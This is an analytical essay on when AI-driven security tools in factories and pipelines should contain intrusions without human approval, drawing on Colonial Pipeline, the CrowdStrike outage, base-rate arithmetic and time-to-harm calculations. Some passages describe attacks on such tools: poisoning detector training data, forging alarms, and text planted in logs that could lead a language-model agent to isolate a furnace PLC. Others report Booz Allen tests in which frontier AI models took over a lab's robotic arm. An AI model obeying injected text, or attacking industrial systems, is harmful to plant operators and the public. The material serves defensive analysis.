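The stoppage at Colonial Pipeline is unusually well documented, although the company is not a manufacturer. Its pipeline carries nearly half the fuel consumed on the US East Coast. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's chief executive says that an employee found a ransom note on the IT network just before 5:00 on the morning of 7 May. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

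A person gave the order, and the control systems were apparently untouched. Four days later, CISA and the FBI reported in *Darkside Ransomware* (2021) no indication that the ransomware had directly affected OT. The supervisor could not have known this. Blount testified that nobody yet knew where the attack had begun or how far it had spread, so stopping everything seemed the surest way to contain it. Questioned by Congress, he argued that "even a one percent chance" of criminals in the OT system justified swift action (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

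A short calculation shows what that argument requires. Let *p* be the probability that an attack will cause harm unless the plant stops, *L* the cost of that harm and *C* the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents the harm entirely, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

At a probability of one percent, stopping the process is justified only if the harm would cost more than 100 times as much as the stoppage. The harm may well be that large for a fuel pipeline, where an attacker with physical control might cause a spill or an explosion. Interrupting the invented plant's furnace costs 60,000 euros, so the harm there would have to exceed 6 million euros. It probably wouldn't reach that amount, because a hardwired cut-out limits what an attacker can do to the furnace. A rule that makes sense for a pipeline could therefore make a factory's security tool far too quick to stop production.

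Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days after the shutdown. By then there had been panic buying and fuel shortages. Fortune (2021) reported that the company also paid a ransom of 4.4 million dollars, most of which the Justice Department later recovered. The ransom was only a small part of the total cost, since drivers and businesses across the eastern United States bore the shortages.

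The restart took a long time partly because of the pipeline's size, but also because staff had to collect readings along the route by hand. Blount said "our OT was not visible", and staff drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line. The company returned some local lines to manual operation within hours. But according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, Blount told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to run the system by hand had been retiring, and executives judged it faster to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls.

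The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, later proposed penalties of $986,400 against Colonial for several probable violations found in inspections in 2020, before the attack. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports the allegation that poor planning for manual shutdown and restart contributed to the national effects of the outage. The law firm Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* quotes a further allegation that Colonial's improvised approach to a manual restart could have increased the risk to the pipeline. These were a regulator's allegations, not a court's findings. They do identify a risk that a security tool could easily miss, because a containment action can be dangerous when the process restarts as well as when it stops.

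### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs a "sensor" on customers' computers that blocks suspicious activity. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update to help the sensor gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops. Neither an attack nor a containment action by the software caused the crashes.

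CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new detection rules that used 21 input values when the sensor's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read that value and the tests revealed no fault. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value there, which made the sensor read past the end of the list in memory and crash. Because this happened in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

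The sensor contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from them. The incident is evidence of a risk that any security software brings into a plant, whether or not the software uses AI or the plant lets it act. It would be wrong to cite the outage as an example of an AI making a bad containment decision.

This risk to a production line depends on which of its computers run the software. PLCs generally do not run Windows, but HMI servers and engineering workstations often do. The Food and Ag-ISAC (2024), a group through which food and agriculture companies share security information, told its members that computers running the older Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 were not affected. A factory whose HMI server ran one of these systems might have had working screens that morning while its newer office computers were down.

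If the invented plant had run the sensor on its newer Windows computers, the process would at first have behaved as it did when the tool isolated the HMI server. Recovery would have been harder because there would have been no firewall rule to delete. A computer that keeps restarting often cannot download a fix, so someone may have to repair each machine in person. By 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike counted about 99 percent of its Windows sensors as online again.

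The update could also have disabled the plant's fallback. A backup HMI helps when a tool isolates the main server, but if both run the same security software and receive the same update, both crash. Requiring a person to approve containment would not have helped, because the sensor crashed without proposing any action to approve. In response, CrowdStrike now releases this kind of content in stages, pausing between them to look for problems, and gives customers more control over where and when it is installed. The invented plant could use that control to update its backup HMI first, and update the main server only after the backup had run for a day without trouble.

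## False alarms and manipulated alarms

Staged updates protect a plant from faulty software, but software that works as designed can still stop the furnace if it misclassifies harmless activity as an attack. If the heaters in the hypothetical plant's furnace start drawing ten percent more power than usual, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Cause | Why the heaters draw more power | What the network shows | What would settle the question |
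|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A technician is testing a repaired heater | An engineer's login and a program download | The job sheet or a phone call |
| Worn sensor | It reads too low, so the PLC heats more to reach the set point | Nothing unusual | A second thermometer |
| Recipe change | The new product needs a higher temperature | A new set point from the HMI server | The production schedule |
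| Sabotage | An intruder has raised the set point or altered the program | A login and a new set point or program, perhaps under a valid account | A comparison with the approved program and recipe |

A tool that measures only heater power cannot distinguish between a worn sensor, an urgent night repair and an attack through the vendor's account. Network traffic helps identify the worn sensor, which produces no logins or commands. But it may not separate the repair from the attack because, according to SecurityWeek, attackers can misuse ordinary functions of control protocols, such as turning devices off or altering settings.

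Regular factory traffic helps a detector only while the process stays the same. According to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, frequent legitimate process changes make false-positive rates hard to tune. A plant could retrain its detector after every change, but the detector might then learn to treat an intruder's changes as normal too.

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish faults from cyberattacks in distributed energy systems by combining computer logs with physical measurements (*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*). Their method is only partly automatic, and one of their five case studies covers a false classification.

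### Error rates in tests

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detection, gives the usual measures. The detection rate is the share of attack events that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

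TP is the number of attack events that the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of harmless events that it flags, and TN is the number it does not flag.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. On the real facility's data, the best classical statistical methods flagged essentially all the altered readings in seven of nine kinds of disturbance. The neural networks never flagged more than 12 percent of the altered readings there, although they caught a drifting sensor perfectly on the simulator. No family of detectors caught a replay attack, in which old readings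 replace the current ones.

These rates are calculated per reading, so a detector that flags 12 percent of readings may still reveal the attack. Blakely also inserted artificial disturbances into recorded data and set the alarm thresholds using the detectors' training data. The facility ran steadily almost throughout, and he expects neural networks to do better in a plant that often starts, stops or changes product. His ranking may therefore not hold for a furnace that heats and cools with every batch.

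Other recent tests produced far more false alarms. In *Data4Cyber* (2026), a collection of attack data from electricity-grid control, two simple detectors caught every attack sample but also flagged 64 percent of the normal ones. A detector that used knowledge of the process flagged only 11 percent of normal samples but missed more attacks. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) tested a detector for Modbus traffic that recognised several attack types almost every time but caught only 8 percent of replay attacks. It also raised roughly 63,000 false alarms on 1,074,707 normal packets, a rate of 5.9 percent.

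The way researchers split their data can also make a detector look better than it is. If test samples come from between the training samples, the detector has already seen nearly identical moments. When *Data4Cyber* separated the training and test periods, the trained detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and have a maximum of 1, fell to between 0.65 and 0.81. According to *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026), the field also relies on a small set of public datasets and on summary scores such as F1, which bias the results.

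### Why most alarms are false

The frequency of attacks matters as much as the quality of the detector. Suppose the invented plant's tool examines 10,000 events a day, such as logins, connections and commands, and one event every 100 days is part of a real intrusion. The share of events that are attacks, called the base rate, is then one in a million. Suppose the tool also detects 95 percent of attack events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

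Over 100 days, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, or ten a day, and on average 0.95 real ones. An alarm is therefore real about 0.1 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for a base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

P(attack | alarm) = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*] = 0.00000095 / (0.00000095 + 0.001) ≈ 0.095 percent

Most people would overestimate the share of alarms that are real, because they consider the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used an office-like example with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, a third of the alarms would be false. At the invented plant's rate of one per 1,000, only about 2 percent would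 be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits how useful a detector can be. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that it was still unclear how low that rate has to be.

This problem is hard to see in tests because test datasets contain so many attacks. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that attacks make up 12.1, 5.8 and 4.0 percent of the test data in three popular datasets. At 12.1 percent, the invented plant's detector would have a precision of over 99 percent. In the factory, with the same error rates, only one in 1,000 of its alarms would be correct.

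A buyer can therefore learn little from a precision figure unless the vendor also states the base rate. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) converts its test results into precision and false alerts per hour at the attack frequency expected in operation. These figures are far more useful to a plant than the original test results, partly because frequent false alerts lead operators to ignore real ones.

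### When prevention systems blocked valid traffic

Automatic blocking caused problems in factories well before the current AI tools. On the Industrial Security Podcast, Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security Solutions, an industrial security vendor, recalls that a new set of attack signatures could make an intrusion prevention system treat half the connections between the supervisory computers and the PLCs as attacks. The system would then cut those connections, and operators who had lost control of several PLCs had to shut the plant down.

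Ginter says that whole plants stopped this way, but he can't remember a specific case, so his account is better evidence of why engineers are cautious than of how often such stoppages happened. He estimates that a refinery that processes 100 million dollars' worth of product a day and needs twelve days to ramp back up to full output would lose about 600 million dollars of product. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the refinery would also use less crude oil.

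Much professional advice reflects this experience. O'Reilly's *Why not intrusion prevention?*, an extract from an industrial cybersecurity handbook, recommends keeping intrusion prevention out of the industrial zone altogether. MITRE's *Network Intrusion Prevention* (2019) is less strict and recommends that plants configure intrusion prevention tools so that they do not disrupt real-time control or safety communications.

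Ginter's guest, whose company sells automated response for industrial networks, argues that plants can avoid these failures. His company tests each response on the equipment it would affect, and plant engineers decide which ones to automate. The system may automatically isolate an engineering workstation that has no part in real-time control, but if the workstation is sending commands to a running process, plant staff carry out the response themselves. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reasoning is sound, because testing a response in advance reduces the harm from each false positive even though it doesn't change how often they occur.

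The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* argues that its many false alarms are acceptable because a missed attack can damage equipment, while a false alarm only leads to an investigation. This is reasonable for a detector that passes alarms to other software or people for checking. But if each alarm closed a firewall, the 63,000 false ones would severely disrupt production.

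*Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2017) used simulations to study a controller that automatically estimated the size of a suspected attack and corrected for it. When the estimate was accurate, false alarms did very little harm because it showed that there was nothing to correct. When the estimate was poor, false alarms at the most sensitive detection setting did more harm than missed attacks at a much less sensitive one.

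### A cost rule for containment

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues proposed that a system should respond to an intrusion only if the damage would cost at least as much as the response. On their scale, a simple probe of an ordinary Windows workstation has a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the system would only log it. Their rule assumes that the alarm is correct. When nearly all alarms are false, the plant also has to factor in the probability that a given alarm is real.

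The calculation for Colonial Pipeline did this, and it needs only one change here: *L* is now the loss that the plant averts by containing the attack at once instead of waiting for more information. With *p* as the probability of an attack and *C* as the cost of containment, the plant should contain at once when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that in a real attack, immediately isolating the invented plant's furnace PLC would prevent 2 million euros of damage, and ending a vendor's session would prevent 400,000 euros.

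| Action | Cost of containment | Loss averted if the attack is real | Probability needed | Expected saving after one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the furnace PLC | €60,000 | €2,000,000 | 3% | €1,900 |
| End the vendor session | €200 | €400,000 | 0.05% | €380 |

A single alarm has a 0.095 percent chance of being real, which is high enough to justify ending the session but far too low to justify isolating the PLC. Catching more attacks would barely raise that chance, which would be only 0.1 percent even if the tool caught every attack. Raising it to 3 percent would require cutting the false-positive rate to about one in 33,000 events, or roughly one false alarm every three days.

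A mistaken isolation costs 60,000 euros if nobody reverses it before the batch spoils. If staff reversed nine in ten mistaken isolations in time, the expected cost would fall to 6,000 euros and the required probability to 0.3 percent, but one alarm would still be too weak to reach that threshold.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) calculates a similar threshold for MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company. It uses a containment cost of 15 million dollars, an expected loss of 92.58 million dollars and a probability of 0.739 that an attacker can exploit the weakness. Dividing the cost by the product of the loss and this probability gives a threshold of 0.219. In the simulated attack, the estimated probability of an attack passed this threshold after 58 seconds of sustained unusual activity, and the system isolated the target automatically. A tool can start from a very low probability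 and reach a high threshold quickly if each new signal adds information.

### What the rule leaves out

The 60,000 and 2 million euros leave out injury, which is the most important omission. If a tool stops the robot while it is moving hot steel, someone may walk into the cell to clear the fault with the load still hanging from the gripper. A delayed response to a real attack could also hurt people. Adding a sum for injury would allow a large enough production loss to outweigh it, so a plant should assess the danger to people separately and rule out any automatic action that could hurt someone, even if the financial calculation favours it. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that trying to express every factor in money and probabilities usually gives misleading results.

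In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a program to defend an emulated network that controls two water tanks. The program sees only counts of data packets, which come from normal operation as well as from attacks, and it can respond by resetting computers or processes. It was effective against the three types of attack they tried. But a reset can disrupt operations, and Le and Stadler say they have not yet taken operational safety into account.

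The rule also compares each action only with waiting, but a plant should compare it with the next milder action. If ending the vendor's session would leave only 200,000 euros at risk, isolating the PLC as well could save at most that amount, and the probability needed to justify isolation would rise from 3 to 30 percent.

The result is also sensitive to the rate of real intrusions, which nobody knows well. If they occurred once in 200 days instead of once in 100, the probability after one alarm would fall to just under 0.05 percent, slightly too low to justify ending the vendor's session. A plant could choose to end it anyway, because ending it by mistake would do so little harm. The furnace decision would stay the same even if the estimated rate were wrong by a factor of ten.

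### How an attacker could make the defence stop the plant

The base-rate calculation assumes that false alarms happen by accident. An attacker who knows that a tool isolates PLCs might trigger false alarms deliberately. Axelsson expected more attacks on detection systems as their use spread, though he mainly had in mind intruders evading these systems or making them ineffective.

One way to manipulate an alarm is to send false signals. Suppose an intruder controls a computer on a plant's network but cannot send the furnace a valid command. If the intruder can produce traffic that resembles an attack on the furnace's programmable logic controller (PLC), the AI security tool may isolate the PLC and spoil the batch.

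The cost rule gives the wrong answer here if the plant uses the probability of an attack. That probability is high because the intruder is real, but isolating the PLC prevents almost no harm because this intruder could not have harmed the furnace. The plant has to estimate the probability of harm that isolation would prevent, which may be close to zero even when someone is certainly in the network.

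A flood of false signals can also hide a real attack. Lee and colleagues describe how too many reports can force a response team to raise its alarm thresholds and so ignore genuine intrusions.

Attackers can also poison the data from which a detector learns. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed attack records into the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors for a water-treatment testbed. When they added attack records equal to 1 percent of the training data, the F1 score of a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours fell from 0.85 to 0.34. The best detector on clean data, a neural network, fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Four simpler methods, which had scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on clean data, lost less than 0.07 even in their worst tests.

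Ozbek and colleagues studied missed attacks in their experiment and did not try to cause shutdowns. Causing shutdowns through false alarms also seems possible in principle. An attacker who removed all records of a rarely used recipe from the training data could make the detector treat that recipe as an attack the next time the plant ran it.

A language-model agent can also be misled by text. It may read log entries, file names and maintenance notes, some of which contain an outsider's words. Because the model receives both its instructions and this material as text, it may follow an outsider's sentence as if plant staff had written it. The sentence might claim that the furnace PLC is infected and that company policy requires immediate isolation. If the agent only drafts reports, it would mislead their readers, but if it controls the firewall, it could isolate the PLC and stop the furnace.

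### Requiring several signals

A plant can reduce both accidental and deliberate false alarms by requiring several independent signals before a tool contains anything. Suppose the invented plant adds a second detector with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. Both would flag only one in a million harmless events (0.001 × 0.001), but they would still both flag 90 percent of attack events (0.95 × 0.95). An event that both flagged would be a real attack about 47 percent of the time, which is easily enough to justify isolating the furnace PLC under the cost rule.

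Real detectors often raise false alarms for the same reason. When the vendor makes an urgent repair at 02:40, the unusual login may trigger one detector, the unscheduled program download another, and a resulting change in how the furnace heats a third. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, an event that both flag is a real attack only about 0.2 percent of the time. To reach the 3 percent needed for the furnace, the second detector must repeat fewer than about 3 in 100 of the first one's false alarms. A plant can check its own false-alarm records for this overlap before it relies on the two detectors together.

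In Ghanem's simulation, weighing signals together produced 11 false positives a day, compared with 22 when each signal had its own threshold. The improvement would have been much larger if the signals were independent. Waiting for the same detector to raise several alarms may help even less, because whatever caused the first alarm often causes the next. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* found in simulations that acting after a fixed number of alarms worked less well than calculating how long to wait.

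Requiring several detectors to raise an alarm before the tool acts also makes attacks easier to miss, especially when the detectors measure different things. One of Blakely's detectors measured sudden changes and rated a sensor frozen at an abnormal value as less suspicious than a healthy one. Another compared readings with their normal levels and detected the frozen sensor almost perfectly. If the plant required alarms from both, the tool would not respond to the frozen sensor.

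Requiring two detectors to agree before the system acts makes it harder for an attacker to stop the plant, because the attacker has to trigger both, unless both get their data from the same compromised server. But it also makes containment easier to avoid, because the attacker has to deceive only one of them. The requirement therefore makes sense for isolating the furnace, where a mistake is expensive, and much less sense for ending a vendor's session.

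The most useful second signal often comes from outside the network. A thermometer with its own wiring can show that the furnace is overheating, and a call to the vendor on a known number can confirm that a technician is making a repair. Both are hard for an intruder on the plant network to forge. But the call takes several minutes, and the program download may finish before anyone answers.

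## Whether there is time to ask a person

Phoning the vendor gives the plant better evidence, but an intruder can keep working during the call. The argument for letting an AI security tool contain attacks without asking anyone starts from this problem. It has three premises:

1. An attack can reach a physical effect before a person decides how to respond.
2. Containment can prevent that effect.
3. Waiting for a person costs more than the tool's occasional mistakes.

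If all three are true, the tool should act alone, because waiting for approval does more harm than it prevents. This holds even though the tool makes mistakes, because a shift leader also makes them, and the attack continues while she decides.

In research for a product that simulates AI attackers, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that a conventional security operations centre took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The simulated attacker took six minutes to gain control of the domain, the system that manages a company's user accounts and computers. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) cites Booz Allen's figure that intruders in 2025 took less than 30 minutes on average to move from their point of entry to other systems. None of these figures is specific to factories,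 and Booz Allen has an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to launch a product that contains threats autonomously.

### How fast an attack can reach the machines

In October 2026 Booz Allen published the results of AI attack tests on industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. The laboratory had hundreds of office and operational technology (OT) devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a supervisory platform with operator screens, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave frontier AI models, the most capable kind, eight attack objectives, and the models achieved all eight.

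The testers told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no program code or engineering documents. The models mapped the network, found weaknesses, reached the production systems and took over a control-room display. In the last test they found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it. One run went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. According to Help Net Security, such work used to require several specialists working for days.

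The Greek news site Infocom reports that the models had to stop and get a person's approval before exploiting a weakness and before taking any action with a physical effect. The tests are therefore good evidence that AI models can quickly get into a position to move machines, but weaker evidence about attacks with no person involved. If the 16 minutes include waiting for approvals, an attacker who needed none would be faster.

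*The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, notes that Booz Allen chose the environment and the objectives and did not name the models. It adds that other researchers would have to replicate the results to establish how broadly they apply. Booz Allen calls its results preliminary. According to Infocom, the consequences in a real plant would depend on its layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

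The plant's firewalls, network segmentation and security software on computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. But the models often got around these obstacles, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands. Removing the default passwords might have delayed them longer.

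An attack can take much longer when it needs a new exploit, a program that uses a flaw in a device. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an exploit from one PLC model to another. This took eight hours and 32 minutes, and researchers repeatedly had to steer the AI away from dead ends. Once they could run their own code on the PLC, though, the AI produced several working attack programs within minutes. A plant may therefore have hours before an intruder gets into a PLC but very little time afterwards.

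The evidence from real attacks is more mixed. An unidentified attacker used commercial AI models against several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey region. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the models greatly sped up the attacker's work in the office network and identified a gateway to the utility's operational systems as a target. The attempt to enter those systems failed. Other attackers have recently caused flooding and pressure loss at US water utilities and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI, according to Help Net Security.

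An intruder who can reach a machine may still not know how to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them. The article argues that sending a command to a controller is easy, but that knowing which valve positions will destroy a compressor takes refrigeration engineering. Most attackers have lacked such knowledge, though AI may help them acquire it. Stopping a machine takes much less knowledge. An intruder in the invented plant who could send the furnace PLC a stop command would cost the plant 60,000 euros without knowing anything about steel.

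So an attack can sometimes succeed before a person decides how to respond, but in many plants it would succeed before anyone detected it. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals in 2025. In *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, Christopher reports that organisations detected 49 percent of incidents within 24 hours and contained 55 percent within 48 hours. *SANS State of OT Security 2025*, a summary of the same survey by the industrial security vendor Dragos, puts the containment figure at 60 percent and counts the 48 hours from detection. Only 21.5 percent of respondents' organisations had an incident, so both containment figures are based on about 70 organisations.

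Some of those organisations may have detected an intruder within minutes, since the survey's figure covers any detection time up to a day. But if a plant needs 24 hours to detect an intruder and 45 minutes to approve a response, removing the approval step would shorten the total by only 3 percent. A tool cannot contain an undetected intrusion, and Dragos reports that just 10 percent of respondents had full visibility of the level where HMI servers operate.

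The best chance of an early alarm is probably when an intruder first connects from outside. Half of the reported incidents began with unauthorised external access, according to Christopher, yet fewer than 15 percent of organisations had advanced controls on remote access, such as session recording or real-time approval. Intruders may be harder to detect later. Infocom reports that in the Booz Allen tests, the models became less conspicuous once they used the equipment's own protocols and connections it already trusted.

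### When containment comes too late

Containment still has to work after an early alarm, and some vendors report that it does. PacketViper claims in a press release, *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026), that its product stopped AI-assisted attackers in all four test runs on power, water, fuel and ventilation networks. It says the product blocked unauthorised commands within two milliseconds and took an average of four minutes and 12 seconds to isolate the attackers' tools from the whole network. The company also claims zero false positives, but four runs are far too few to establish how often a tool would stop legitimate work.

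A more basic difficulty is that cutting off an intruder does not undo what the intruder has already done to the process. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, study what they call too-late-to-recover vulnerabilities. Every process has some margin for recovery, such as free space in a tank or distance between two robots. A system has this vulnerability if an attacker can use up so much of the margin before detection that the plant's prescribed recovery procedure can no longer return the process to a safe state. The attacker does not have to stay hidden or disable the recovery procedure.

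Their simplest example is a tank in a water-treatment testbed. The water normally stands at 80 units, the alarm sounds at 90, and the tank overflows above 100. In the attack, the level first creeps up to just below the alarm threshold and then rises quickly. The control system checks for alarms and responds only at set intervals, so the water has reached 96 by the time recovery begins. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but the valve takes about 3 seconds to close and the water keeps rising at about 1.5 units per second:

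96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5

The tank overflows by half a unit, although detection and response both worked as designed.

Abbas and colleagues call this kind of failure infeasible recovery. In another example, two robots take turns at a shared kiln. Small changes in speed, all within the permitted limits, bring the robots closer together until slowing them gradually can no longer prevent a collision. An emergency stop is not a solution either, because it may make a robot drop its load.

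In other cases, the plant can still carry out the recovery procedure, but doing so creates a new danger. If a chemical reactor overheats, the procedure may be to increase cooling and release gas into a scrubber, which neutralises it. If an attacker has already strained the shared cooling and neutralising equipment, this response is likely to release toxic gas. A tool that carried out the procedure automatically would cause the same release as an operator following the written instructions, only sooner, though an experienced operator might notice the strain on the scrubber.

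Abbas and colleagues searched for such attacks by having a language model propose manipulations, which they then tested on software copies of the controllers. Of 517 validated scenarios on three testbeds, 392 (76 percent) left the process past recovery, meaning that recovery was either infeasible (222) or unsafe (170). They also tried two existing attack detectors. Of the attacks each one detected, 72 percent for one and 80 percent for the other were already past recovery when detected. Engineers at a real fertiliser plant confirmed a vulnerability that the method found there.

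These percentages do not show how often real attacks are past recovery, because the researchers were searching for such attacks and assumed an attacker who understood the process. Among attacks generated by two older tools, only 7 and 8 percent met the definition.

They assume that the attacker loses remote access as soon as the system detects the attack, which matters a great deal for the second premise. Containment is therefore already automatic and immediate in these 392 scenarios, and the process still cannot recover. Removing human approval from the containment step would not have let the process recover in any of them.

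An earlier alarm could help. If the tank's alarm sounded at 89 instead of 90 and everything else stayed the same, recovery would begin at 95 and the water would peak at 99.5. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, so a plant should pair the earliest alarms with actions that do little harm.

The tank also shows that some responses have to be automatic, since nobody can consider an alarm properly in a few seconds. The device that triggers them can be much simpler than an AI security tool. A level switch that closes the valve responds to the height of the water, so it doesn't need to determine whether an attacker, a stuck valve or a careless operator caused the rise. The hardwired cut-out on the invented plant's furnace works the same way.

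### The time condition

For a response to prevent harm, detection, decision and action must together take less time than the attack takes to cause the harm:

*t*_detect + *t*_decide + *t*_act < *t*_harm

Here *t*_detect is the time from the start of the attack to the alarm, and *t*_decide is the time from the alarm to an approved response. *t*_act is the time from approval until the response takes effect, including the seconds a valve takes to close. If the water in the tank rises at 1.5 units per second throughout, it reaches the rim 6.7 seconds after passing the alarm threshold. Recovery begins after 4 seconds and the valve takes another 3 to close, so the response takes effect after 7 seconds, a third of a second too late.

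The same calculation applies to a network intrusion. Suppose an intruder with a stolen vendor password logs in through the example plant's gateway. The tool raises an alarm at minute 6, and the intruder will enter the control network at minute 16 unless stopped. Getting approval takes 12 minutes, and ending the session takes one.

| Minute | If a person must approve | If ending the session is pre-approved |
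|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder logs in | The intruder logs in |
| 6 | The tool raises an alarm and asks for approval | The tool raises an alarm and starts to end the session |
| 7 | The intruder is still working | The session has ended |
| 16 | The intruder enters the control network | The intruder is outside the gateway |
| 18 | Approval arrives | A person has reviewed the alarm |
| 19 | The session ends, three minutes too late | The vendor can log in again if the alarm was false |

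The response takes 19 minutes with the 12-minute approval step (6 + 12 + 1) and 7 minutes without it (6 + 1). The plant could keep the approval step if it took less than nine minutes. If approval took the 45 minutes that Booz Allen measured, the session would end at minute 52.

The deadline in this example is minute 16, when the intruder enters the control network, even though no machine has come to harm yet. After that, ending the vendor's session may no longer remove the intruder, who could have found another way to stay connected. Each containment action has its own deadline, the last moment when it still works. A plant has to estimate these deadlines in advance, and for an action that causes little disruption, it makes sense to plan for a very fast attacker.

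Missing the early deadline also makes containment more expensive. In one of the Booz Allen tests, a single supervisory gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The invented plant could remove an intruder at minute 7 for 200 euros. If the intruder later gained similar access through the HMI server, the plant might have to isolate that server, and the operators would lose their view of all three cells.

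The third premise is plausible, then, for ending a vendor session. Waiting can let the intruder reach the machines, and mistakes do little enough harm to satisfy the cost rule even though almost every alarm is false. The premise is much less plausible for isolating the furnace PLC. The invented plant has about ten false alarms a day, so the tool's mistakes would be frequent. Isolating the furnace on every alarm would disturb most of the six four-hour batches the furnace can process in a day.

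Waiting for a person to decide about the furnace may also cost less than it seems. The earlier estimate that isolation would save 2 million euros in a real attack applies only if a person would be too late. If only one attack in ten did its damage during the 12 minutes needed for approval, acting immediately would save an average of 200,000 euros per attack, and under the cost rule the tool would again need a 30 percent probability of an attack to isolate the PLC without asking.

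### More disruptive actions

A mild automatic action can give a person time to decide about a severe one. In this timeline, the tool has already ended the vendor's session by minute 7. If this removed the intruder, a person can take the full 12 minutes, or an hour, to decide whether to isolate the furnace. The timeline then doesn't justify isolating it automatically, even though approval for that would also arrive at minute 18.

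This may not work if the intruder has a second way in. For that case, the plant could pre-approve isolating the engineering workstation, which is still much less disruptive than isolating the furnace unless an engineer is using the workstation for an urgent repair.

A supporter of automatic action could reply that the tool should isolate the furnace first and let a person review the decision afterwards. This is a good reply when the process can tolerate a short interruption. Whether it can depends on a second time condition, which applies when the alarm is false:

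*t*_review + *t*_reverse < *t*_disruption

The plant must discover the mistake and undo the containment before the containment causes a loss. Suppose reviewing the alarm takes 12 minutes and reconnecting the furnace takes one. If the PLC keeps heating without the network and the batch has more than two hours left, 13 minutes of isolation will probably do no damage. If the PLC switches off the heaters after ten seconds, the batch is lost long before anyone finishes the review. The conveyor leaves even less time because its limit is 1.5 seconds.

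Isolation can still cause harm even if it passes this test. Ten false alarms a day at 13 minutes each would leave the operators unable to see or command the furnace for more than two hours a day. The process might keep running, but the tool, not an attacker, would repeatedly make it lose control integrity. The plant would need a much more reliable signal before letting the tool isolate the furnace, even briefly.

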